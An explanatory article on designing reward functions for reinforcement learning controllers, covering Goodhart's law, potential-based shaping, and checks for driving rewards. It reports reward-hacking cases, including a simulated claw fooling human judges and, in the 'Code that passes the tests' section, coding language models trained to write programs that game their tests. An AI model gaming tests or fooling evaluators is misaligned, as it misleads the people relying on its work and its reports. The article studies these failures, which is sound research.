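# Designing and testing the reward signal for reinforcement learning controllers in real-world use

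## What a reward signal is and why it is hard to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many trials it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to build controllers for cars, cooling plants, robots and the magnets that hold a fusion plasma in place. Training produces the control rules, which an engineer would work out directly for a conventional controller. The engineer influences these rules mostly through the reward, by writing a formula for what counts as good operation.

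### The control loop

Learning proceeds in discrete steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything that matters for what happens next. The controller usually sees only part of the state, through sensors, and those readings are its observations. It picks an action $a_t$, such as a valve setting or a coil voltage, and the system moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, $\pi$. One run of the system, as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. The reward function $r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ gives a number, $r_t$ for short, at each step, the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

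$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^{2} r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T} r_T\,\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the trajectories that the policy produces, because the same policy can produce different trajectories on the same system. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps ahead has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

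The discount factor is part of what the designer specifies. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out that the system does not determine its value, and that the designer also chooses between a discounted sum of rewards, a plain sum over a set number of steps and an average per step. In the paper's example, gold nuggets of different sizes lie at different distances in a field. Whether the learner goes for small nuggets nearby or a big one farther off depends on the discount factor as well as on the reward for each nugget, so two engineers who agree on every reward can still get different behaviour if they choose different discount factors.

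Most of this will be familiar to control engineers, who minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign changed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out this equivalence and uses "utility" for the value of a whole trajectory, which in reinforcement learning is the return. (Vamplew and colleagues use the word a bit more widely, for any function that a designer applies to the summed rewards.) Reinforcement learning does, however, give the designer more freedom. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine. Their paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describes traditional control as keeping the error between a target and a measured value small, whereas a reward can be any function of state and action. It can combine several errors, penalise large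 coil currents, or use quantities that are hard to measure on the real machine, if the simulator can compute them.

Training and the reward calculation both take place in a simulator. Tracey and colleagues note that the reward "is not computed during deployment". The deployed policy only maps sensor readings to voltages. It may therefore have no running measure of its own performance, so if conditions drift until it performs badly, there may be no falling score to alert operators. Operators who want such a measure have to build it separately.

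Even a learner that keeps training in the field can stop observing its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives the reward and then leaves. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the learner can no longer observe them.

### Meaningful and robust

The textbook justification for using a single number is the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that even if the hypothesis is true, it does not help designers find the right signal or tell whether a given signal is right.

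A reward signal should be meaningful and robust. It is meaningful if it ranks outcomes as the people affected would rank them, and robust if that ranking holds under strong optimisation and in every operating condition. The intended objective is what those people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function used in training is a proxy reward that stands in for this objective. A proxy can correctly rank every trajectory its designers examined and still not be robust, because optimisation or a change in conditions, such as bad weather, can produce trajectories they never examined.

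Muslimani and colleagues measure how closely a reward function matches a person's preferences with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the measure counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order ($P$) and in the opposite order ($Q$). With no ties, the coefficient equals $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, which runs from 1 for full agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. If a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, whereas most people would surely prefer to stay parked. These four outcomes form six pairs, so if a person disagrees with the reward function only on that one, it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score is fairly high despite such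 a serious disagreement because the coefficient counts pairs without weighing them by what is at stake.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts any failure of the reward to preserve the intended ranking of behaviours as misspecification. Once a controller has finished training, a ranking error does damage only if it changes which behaviour scores best. Errors lower in the ranking can also do damage when a controller learns on the live plant, because it runs many mediocre policies along the way and people are affected by them.

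Tuning even a small reward function is laborious. For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice in each pair, and the return each clip earned under their current weights. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Learners trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five people. The standard error on the 20% was also 20 percentage points, roughly what would result if one of the five reward functions worked every time and the other four never did. Participants made 44 adjustments on average with the coefficient and 50 without it. The study was small, and it tested an easy version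 of the problem, because the experimenters supplied the eight quantities to be weighted and a single expert's preferences defined success.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Real tasks rarely come with a list of quantities to reward. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside, including pollution and climate. The designer has to find all of these attributes, quantify each one, and combine them into one number, even though they share no common unit. Sometimes the designer cannot put a reliable figure on an attribute at all. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that could gamble on exploratory digging at the risk of breaching its supply contracts. The company knows the contractual penalty but not the harm to its reputation. They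 suggest training a set of policies, one for each guess at the reputational harm, and letting the managers choose among the resulting behaviours. The choice still depends on a guess, but the managers can see the behaviour each guess produces.

It also matters whose ranking the signal should follow. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents all have a stake in how a car drives, and Knox and colleagues expect the proper weight for each group's interests to vary by region and even between uses of the same car. They suggest that ideal design might need many reward functions for one task. By 2021, they had found no research on measuring how well a utility function matches stakeholders' interests. The alignment coefficient partly fills that gap, but it takes one person's ranking as given and does not specify who that person should be.

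Timing also makes a reward hard to specify. Much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, but a learner rewarded only at the end has trouble working out which of thousands of earlier actions mattered. Operators tuning a particle accelerator face the same problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the true outcome is known only once the sequence is over, so designers add intermediate rewards for getting part of the beam through. Adding rewards for behaviour thought to help, in order to speed up learning, is called reward shaping, and it is common in published driving rewards. Each added reward encodes a guess about how to do the task, and the learner may find a way to collect it that has little to do with the task.

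Sensors rarely measure the thing people care about. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from fundamental objectives and derive measurable stand-ins. Their stand-in for time is trip duration in seconds, which is a reasonable measure. Their stand-in for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a high peak. They list three ways a stand-in can fail: no measurable one exists, it exists but training cannot observe it, or the learner can game it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a well-known case of gaming, in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball and human judges watching through a camera supplied the reward. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and the judges rewarded it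 because it looked like a grasp.

Finally, a controller can encounter conditions that its designers did not anticipate. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) gives the examples of interference from other people and machines, materials that a robot's gripper cannot handle, and parts that wear out. The reward function still returns a number in these situations, even if its designer never considered them, and nothing about the number shows that it is meaningless.

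### Goodhart's law

Optimisation widens each of these gaps. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of school exams. Marks normally correlate with knowledge, but a student under enough pressure to get marks can also raise them by cheating, without learning more.

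The same researchers tested how often this happens to reinforcement learners. They built small artificial worlds (grids, trees, random networks of states) and drew two reward functions at random for each. One served as the true reward, meaning the intended objective. They blended it with increasing amounts of the other to make a series of proxies, each a little further from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. That percentage is not a reliable guide to engineering practice, because engineers do not write reward functions at random and a working plant has vastly more states than these worlds did.

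Karwowski and colleagues' explanation for the rise and fall is more useful than the percentage. In a finite world, a policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces and corners, and maximising a reward means moving as far as possible through this solid in the direction set by that reward, which leads to a corner. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, the early part of the path improves both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn along it, and the turn that still gains proxy reward may lose true reward. A proxy close enough to the true reward still leads to the same corner as the true reward would, but one a little further off leads to a different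 corner, possibly a much worse one.

A proxy that has worked well gives limited assurance about what will happen when the optimiser improves. In four simulated environments, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that more capable learners often earned higher proxy reward but lower true reward than weaker ones, in some instances with a sudden drop in true reward past a threshold of capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more extreme result, that under certain conditions random or simple behaviour is safe but competent pursuit of a fixed, slightly wrong objective is catastrophic. The proof assumes an agent that chooses its policy with full knowledge of its environment, which no plant controller has. The paper also notes that most recorded cases of reward hacking (behaviour that raises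 the proxy reward while the intended objective gets worse) have been benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning that a flawed objective can become more dangerous as controllers become more capable, not as a forecast for a cooling plant.

### Three causes of bad behaviour

A controller may misbehave because its reward function is wrong, because its policy has not learned enough to maximise a sound reward function, or because conditions in use differ from those in training, where both were adequate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that people in machine learning tend to overlook insufficient learning as a separate failure because they assume that training produces a model that satisfies its objective.

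A teaching example in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how similar a wrong reward and insufficient learning can look. The learner starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is in the opposite corner. Two other cells are pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, entering a pit gives −10 and ends the run, and any other step gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95. Students then change the pit reward and observe the effect.

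The arithmetic fits on the back of an envelope. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and has a return of 6.38. The nearest pit is four steps away. With a pit reward of $R$, walking into it returns

$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) + 0.95^3 R \approx -0.285 + 0.857R$$

The two routes are worth the same at $R = 7.774$. The goal is the better destination when $R$ is smaller, and the pit is better when $R$ is larger.

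| Pit reward | Return from the nearest pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | What the learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | go to the goal | went to a pit in 10 of 10 training runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | go to the pit | went to a pit in 10 of 10 training runs |

With a pit reward of +20, the reward is misspecified. The learner found the best policy for the reward as written, so more training would only reinforce it. With a pit reward of +5, the best policy is still to go to the goal, but the learner failed to find it. The pit is closer and ends the run, so the learner rarely reached the goal and its estimates never reflected the goal's value. The remedy in this case is more exploration. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking. Whether the reward is misspecified also depends on the discount factor. With no discounting, the two routes break even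 at a pit reward of 9.6, so a pit reward of 9 is harmless at a discount factor of 1 but a misspecification at 0.95.

Jueng answered the question by computing the best policy exactly, which is possible with 25 cells but infeasible for a power station. A test that takes less computation often works. The designer records a run that people approve of, controlling the system by hand if necessary, and computes its return under the training reward. If that return is higher than the return for the behaviour people object to, the learner failed to find a better policy and the training is at fault. If it is lower, the reward function ranks a bad run above a good one. In the grid, walking to the goal by hand gives a return of 6.38, which is higher than the return from the pit when the pit is set to +5 but lower when it is set to +20.

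That comparison would reveal no fault in the reward for CoinRun, a video game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earns 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still competently dodging enemies and obstacles. The reward was correct throughout, but reaching the coin and going right had earned the same return in every training level, so training could not distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

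An engineer cannot randomise everything, so it helps to know where a change might occur. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five places: the starting conditions, the observations, the mechanism that carries out the policy, the dynamics of the system and the reward itself. In the paper's experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of methods varied with where the change occurred, so a controller that copes with altered dynamics may still fail with altered observations. None of the studies the paper mapped tested a change in how the system's state becomes an observation, which is the kind of change a drifting sensor would cause.

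## A bicycle and a boat that earned reward by circling

Shaping rewards fail most visibly when a learner can collect the same one repeatedly. This happened in two simulations, eighteen years apart. A designer can prevent it with a short piece of algebra from 1999, provided the underlying reward is right.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a particular place. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that the goal was 1,000 metres from the start and that the 1998 design used two neural networks (functions that training adjusts), one for balance and one for steering. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a goal that far away, so a reward for arrival alone would give it little to learn from. In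 early trials, the researchers therefore rewarded the learner for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away.

The learner rode in circles around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought the bicycle nearer the goal and received no penalty on the other half. In some later retellings, the bicycle circles the goal instead, but a perfect circle centred on the goal would have earned nothing because the distance would never change.

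Suppose the goal is ten moves away, and each move towards it earns +1 while each move away earns 0. Riding straight to the goal earns +10 and ends the run. A lap of two moves forward and two moves back earns +2 and returns the learner to where it began. Six laps therefore earn +12, more than reaching the goal, and the learner can keep circling to earn more.

Discounting does not fix this. With a discount factor of 0.99, the straight ride has a return of 9.56 and endless laps have a return of 50.5. A bonus for arriving would have to exceed about 45 before the straight ride beat this lap, or about 495 if the discount factor were 0.999. A designer who picked a bonus of 100 because it looked large would get a bicycle that arrives with a discount factor of 0.99 but circles with 0.999.

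### The boat

In the second case, the researchers did no shaping and used a score that someone else had written. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

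OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, timing each large loop to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it raced better than a person.

More training would not have helped, because OpenAI reports that circling in the lagoon earned a higher score than any boat could get by completing the course in the normal way. Comparing the scores of a lagoon run and a hand-played race would have revealed the problem, as in the earlier example of the grid with pits, but only once somebody had a lagoon run. Before training, a designer would have had to notice that the targets reappeared.

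In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can judge a reward function separately from its environment. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path only if the items don't reappear. They also report a case similar to the bicycle, from a set of combat tasks built on the game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Units of one faction, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. The agents learned to avoid killing these units, let their shields recover, and then shoot the shields down again. The reward counted every shield point lost and subtracted nothing when the point returned, the same flaw as in the bicycle's rewards of +1 and 0.

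In NetHack, a dungeon game, success is too rare to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the real goal.

### Hints that cancel out

The bicycle's designers could have kept their hint and removed the loop by charging as much for retreat as they paid for approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which can be any function of the state. For the bicycle, minus the distance to the goal would do. The designer then adds to the ordinary reward at each step

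$$F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the learner uses. The discounted sum of these extra rewards along a trajectory is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the learner arrives there and subtracted when it leaves, both times multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so these terms cancel. Only the terms for the starting and final states remain. The final term is zero if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero, and in a run that never ends it shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The starting state's potential doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and whichever policy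 was best before is still best.

Here is the lap again with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of minus the number of moves left to the goal:

| Move | Distance to goal | Approach rewarded, retreat free | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 10 → 9 | +1 | −9 + 10 = +1 |
| Towards | 9 → 8 | +1 | −8 + 9 = +1 |
| Away | 8 → 9 | 0 | −9 + 8 = −1 |
| Away | 9 → 10 | 0 | −10 + 9 = −1 |
| Whole lap | 10 → 10 | +2 | 0 |

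A learner that rides five laps and then goes to the goal now collects +10 in extra reward, the same as if it had gone straight there. Under the original scheme, the laps would have doubled its extra reward.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra reward favors neither circling nor riding straight, even though the same lap earns +0.39. The discounted total over endless laps is exactly 10, the same as for the straight ride, so the learner's preference depends only on the underlying reward for reaching the goal.

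The cancellation depends on how runs end. When $\gamma = 1$, the argument holds only if every run eventually ends. A simulator's time limit can also prevent the cancellation if the learner treats the cut-off as a true ending and the potential of the last state isn't zero. The leftover term then rewards the bicycle for being close to the goal when time runs out, even if it never arrives.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from adding rewards of this form, rescaling the reward by a positive factor, or adding a constant, any change may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the system. They traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards without this form, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later showed that certain kinds of knowledge about the system's dynamics do not widen the choice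 of added rewards. An engineer might still use an unsafe hint successfully on a particular plant, and driving researchers often use such hints, but the engineer then has to show that the plant has no loop that earns extra reward.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives perhaps the best intuition for why potential-based shaping is safe. Many learners keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved for several such algorithms that starting these estimates from the potential produces the same updates throughout training as adding the potential-based rewards. The potential acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. A bad potential can waste a lot of training time, but it does not change what the learner is trying to maximise.

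A potential cannot repair a wrong reward, because adding it leaves the best policy unchanged. If circling in the lagoon is the best policy under the CoastRunners score, it remains the best policy after any potential-based addition to that score. DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a case of shaping without a potential, with the targets as hints towards finishing the race. That matches how players understand the game, but on OpenAI's account the score did not directly reward progress, so there was no correct reward for a potential to preserve. A designer would first have to add a reward for finishing, and could then turn the targets into a potential, for instance by counting how many different ones the boat has hit. The learner would also need to observe which targets it has already hit, so that the potential depends only on what it can observe.

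### Means treated as ends

In their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto tell designers to keep their knowledge of how to do a task out of the reward. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, even a very small amount of such knowledge in the reward can do harm in some environments.

Their example has three states with different true rewards: 0 in the ordinary state, −1 in the means state, and a large number $M$ in the end state. The agent can move or stay. A move from the ordinary state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. A move from the means state leads straight to the end state, and from there the agent returns to the ordinary state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

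With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves needs 102 steps on average for a round trip and nets 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. Suppose the designer, knowing that the means leads to the end, gives the means a proxy reward of +5, a twentieth of the reward for the end. An agent that reaches the means and stays there earns 5 per step in proxy reward, while the round trip earns only 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The optimiser therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy in this world can get. Even a proxy reward of +1 would keep it there, since the round trip would then earn 101 in 102 steps, which is less than 1 per step.

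The general theorem concerns a proxy that mixes the true reward with the value of each state, which is the future reward a person can expect from being there. For any share $\beta$ of value in the mixture, however small, the best policy for the proxy is the worst for the true reward once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. For a share of 10%, the proof covers every $M$ above 900 with $\epsilon$ below 1/30. Karwowski and colleagues used the same geometry. Because the agent can reach the end so rarely, the solid of achievable visit frequencies (here a triangle) is nearly flat, so a slight change in the reward's direction moves the optimal policy to a different corner.

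Two properties make an environment this sensitive. It has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and it has states with good prospects that the agent can occupy or revisit freely, although they earn much less than the average. The bicycle and boat tasks have both properties. The agent can reach the goal or the finishing line only once, but it can repeatedly move nearer the goal or hit a target, which is worth nothing in itself. Marklund and colleagues admit that their theorem covers only their three-state world and that their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. The two properties are still useful because a designer can look for them before training.

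Together with the 1999 result, the example also shows how much depends on the way a designer turns a hint into reward. The value of a state makes an excellent potential, because the learner gains that amount by arriving, loses the same amount by leaving, and, without discounting, gains nothing by staying. If the designer instead adds the state's value to the reward on every visit, it can ruin the policy.

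Replacing the handwritten reward with human judgment does not necessarily avoid the problem. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling, which is plausible for a mistake so easy to see. But people often prefer a situation because of where it leads, while the usual algorithm for learning a reward from preferences assumes that they judge only the rewards inside the clips they compare. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count future prospects, and compare single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value function, which completely confuses means with ends. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

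Marklund and colleagues find the pattern in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. It earned learned reward for reaching the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist earns nothing more from a patient who is cured and leaves, so the policy with the highest proxy reward never moves patients on to resisting for longer periods. They expect the provider would notice and fix that, but worry that the therapist might then settle on some other intermediate step.

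### Code that passes the tests

The same gap appears when developers reward coding agents (language models that write and run programs) for passing tests, since the developers want programs that work. For *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, each with ten tests, and instructed them to write correct solutions. One version of each model earned reward for passing all ten tests. The other earned it only for passing at least one test and failing at least one, which simulates a broken testing environment. After training, 59% to 67% of the second group's programs passed some tests and failed others, compared with 11% to 15% of the first group's. The result shows that training can override an explicit instruction to write correct code. It does not show how often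 deployed agents exploit their tests, because the researchers built the second reward to favour faulty programs. The first reward was also a proxy, since a program can pass ten tests and still be wrong.

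## Driving rewards and eight checks a designer can run

People found the faults in the bicycle and boat rewards by watching trained agents misbehave. A designer can find many faults in a driving reward earlier, with a few lines of arithmetic. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied 10 of these closely and usually wrote to the authors for missing details.

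The checks tell a designer to look for:

1. rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged;
2. a pair of trips that the reward function ranks in the opposite order from nearly everyone;
3. a tolerance for risk that people would reject;
4. bad behaviour in a trained policy that earns extra reward;
5. outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward;
6. two terms that measure the same outcome;
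7. a reward function that someone adjusted until the trained policy looked good;
8. an incomplete description of the learning problem.

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first five checks as a fault in the reward function, and a failure on the last three as a warning.

### Hints about how to drive

In 13 of the 19 papers, designers rewarded or penalised a style of driving. They rewarded agents for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel and, in one paper, having the turn signal on. Most of these rewards and penalties usually fit good driving, but exceptions are easy to think of. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic driver more room.

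Such a hint is safe if the designer adds it through a potential, as the bicycle's designers could have done. Eight of the 10 closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the rest of the reward or discussed any guarantee, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two, on a racing game, noted that its cars missed the best line around the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

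A legitimate reward term can also discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that fuel and collisions both matter in themselves, so with the right weights a trade between them makes the trip better overall, and the fuel penalty would be far too small to affect collisions. Lane-centring doesn't matter in itself, so an agent that gives up something valuable to get more of it makes the trip worse.

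The line between a hint and an outcome is not always clear. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, based for example on time to collision (how soon two vehicles would collide if they kept their current speed and direction). A near miss damages nothing, so by the first check this penalty is a hint. But a near miss may frighten the passengers, and their experience is one of the outcomes a driving reward should cover. A designer who only wants the penalty to speed up learning can turn it into a potential without having to decide whether it is a hint or an outcome.

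### A crash compared with a parked car

The second check is whether a reward function ranks two trips the way almost everyone would. Knox and colleagues chose a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and computed the return of each under the published reward functions. They excluded one of the 10 papers because its car apparently could not collide with anything. Seven of the remaining nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

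The calculation needs no trained agent. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. As Knox and colleagues report the formula, it subtracted 2 points for fully leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. A car that drives halfway along a 1 km route, reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and sustains total collision damage earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

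| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA benchmark, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA with a reward for speed, 1 km | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Turn at an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

These returns depend on assumptions about speed, route length and how the crash happens. Knox and colleagues listed their assumptions and expected that other reasonable choices would not change the rankings. They left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. (For the crash in the crowd, the article prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives −2,342, and only that figure fits the article's later results.)

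In the roundabout task, the reward function subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the run. If a broken-down vehicle blocked the road, a human driver would wait. Under this reward function, however, waiting ten seconds loses as many points as driving into the vehicle, and the penalty for waiting keeps growing until the 50-second time limit. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same problem with progress rewards in general.

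### How many crashes break even

Ranking a certain crash below a parked car is a low bar. A real policy completes most trips and crashes on some, so the designer also needs to know how often it can crash before the reward function ranks it below staying parked. Knox and colleagues find this rate with an indifference point, an idea from utility theory. If one outcome is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle. For driving, the indifference point is the probability $p$ of completing the trip at which

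$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return of a trajectory.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns +1 per kilometre, a crash halfway earns −20, and staying parked earns 0. A completed trip then returns 10 and a crash returns 5 − 20 = −15. This reward function passes the parked-car comparison, because −15 is less than 0. If $p$ is the probability of completing a trip, the indifference point satisfies $0 = 10p - 15(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. The car then completes three trips for every two that end in a crash. It covers 30 km on the completed trips and 10 km on the others, or 20 km per crash. A car that crashes every 21 km on average would therefore rank above one that stays parked.

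The match between a penalty of 20 and a break-even rate of 20 km per crash is no accident. With a penalty of $C$, the car completes $(C-5)/10$ trips per crash at the indifference point, so the distance per crash is

$$10 \times \frac{C-5}{10} + 5 = C \text{ kilometres}$$

The car earns 1 point per kilometre, so it breaks even when the number of kilometres between crashes equals the crash penalty. If people will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres, the penalty has to be about 1,000,000 points. A designer choosing a penalty by intuition is unlikely to pick a number that large.

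The two published reward functions that passed the parked-car comparison did poorly here. At the intersection, the indifference point is 0.835, so an agent could crash on about one turn in six, or once every 0.11 km, before parking became the better choice. The reward for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even rate of 1.02 km per crash.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans aged 16 to 17 drive between police-recorded collisions. This age group has the most collisions per kilometre. They then multiplied the risk by 37 to represent a drunk driver of that age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest would still rank driving above parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager, which implies that the teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km.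 In the 10 km example, requiring even the teenager's level of safety would take a penalty of 2,000 instead of 20.

The human figures are rough, and the comparison is somewhat harsh. A simulator counts scrapes that nobody would report to the police, and a short task at an intersection or in a crowd has more hazards per kilometre than ordinary driving. One of the nine reward functions came from the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road safety standards. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

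Even a sensible indifference point only rules out policies that are worse than not driving. Among the rest, the penalty still determines how much crash risk the learner accepts in exchange for speed and progress. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money so that people can inspect this tradeoff. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1 and only distance and deaths counted, driving would break even with parking at one death per 11.6 million km. It is easier to debate whether that rate is acceptable than whether a collision weight of 0.00002 is.

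### Will the car refuse to move?

One objection to such large penalties is that a car will learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs to improve. A beginner that crashes every kilometre loses about a million points per kilometre under the strict penalty.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the reward function is the wrong place to fix it. The reward function defines the task, and the task is the same for a beginner as for a skilled driver. Whether a given penalty discourages driving depends on how well the current policy drives, so a penalty lenient enough for a beginner will be too lenient for a better driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or adding shaping rewards that are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value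 as the policy improves. The leniency is then temporary and does not affect which policy is best at the end.

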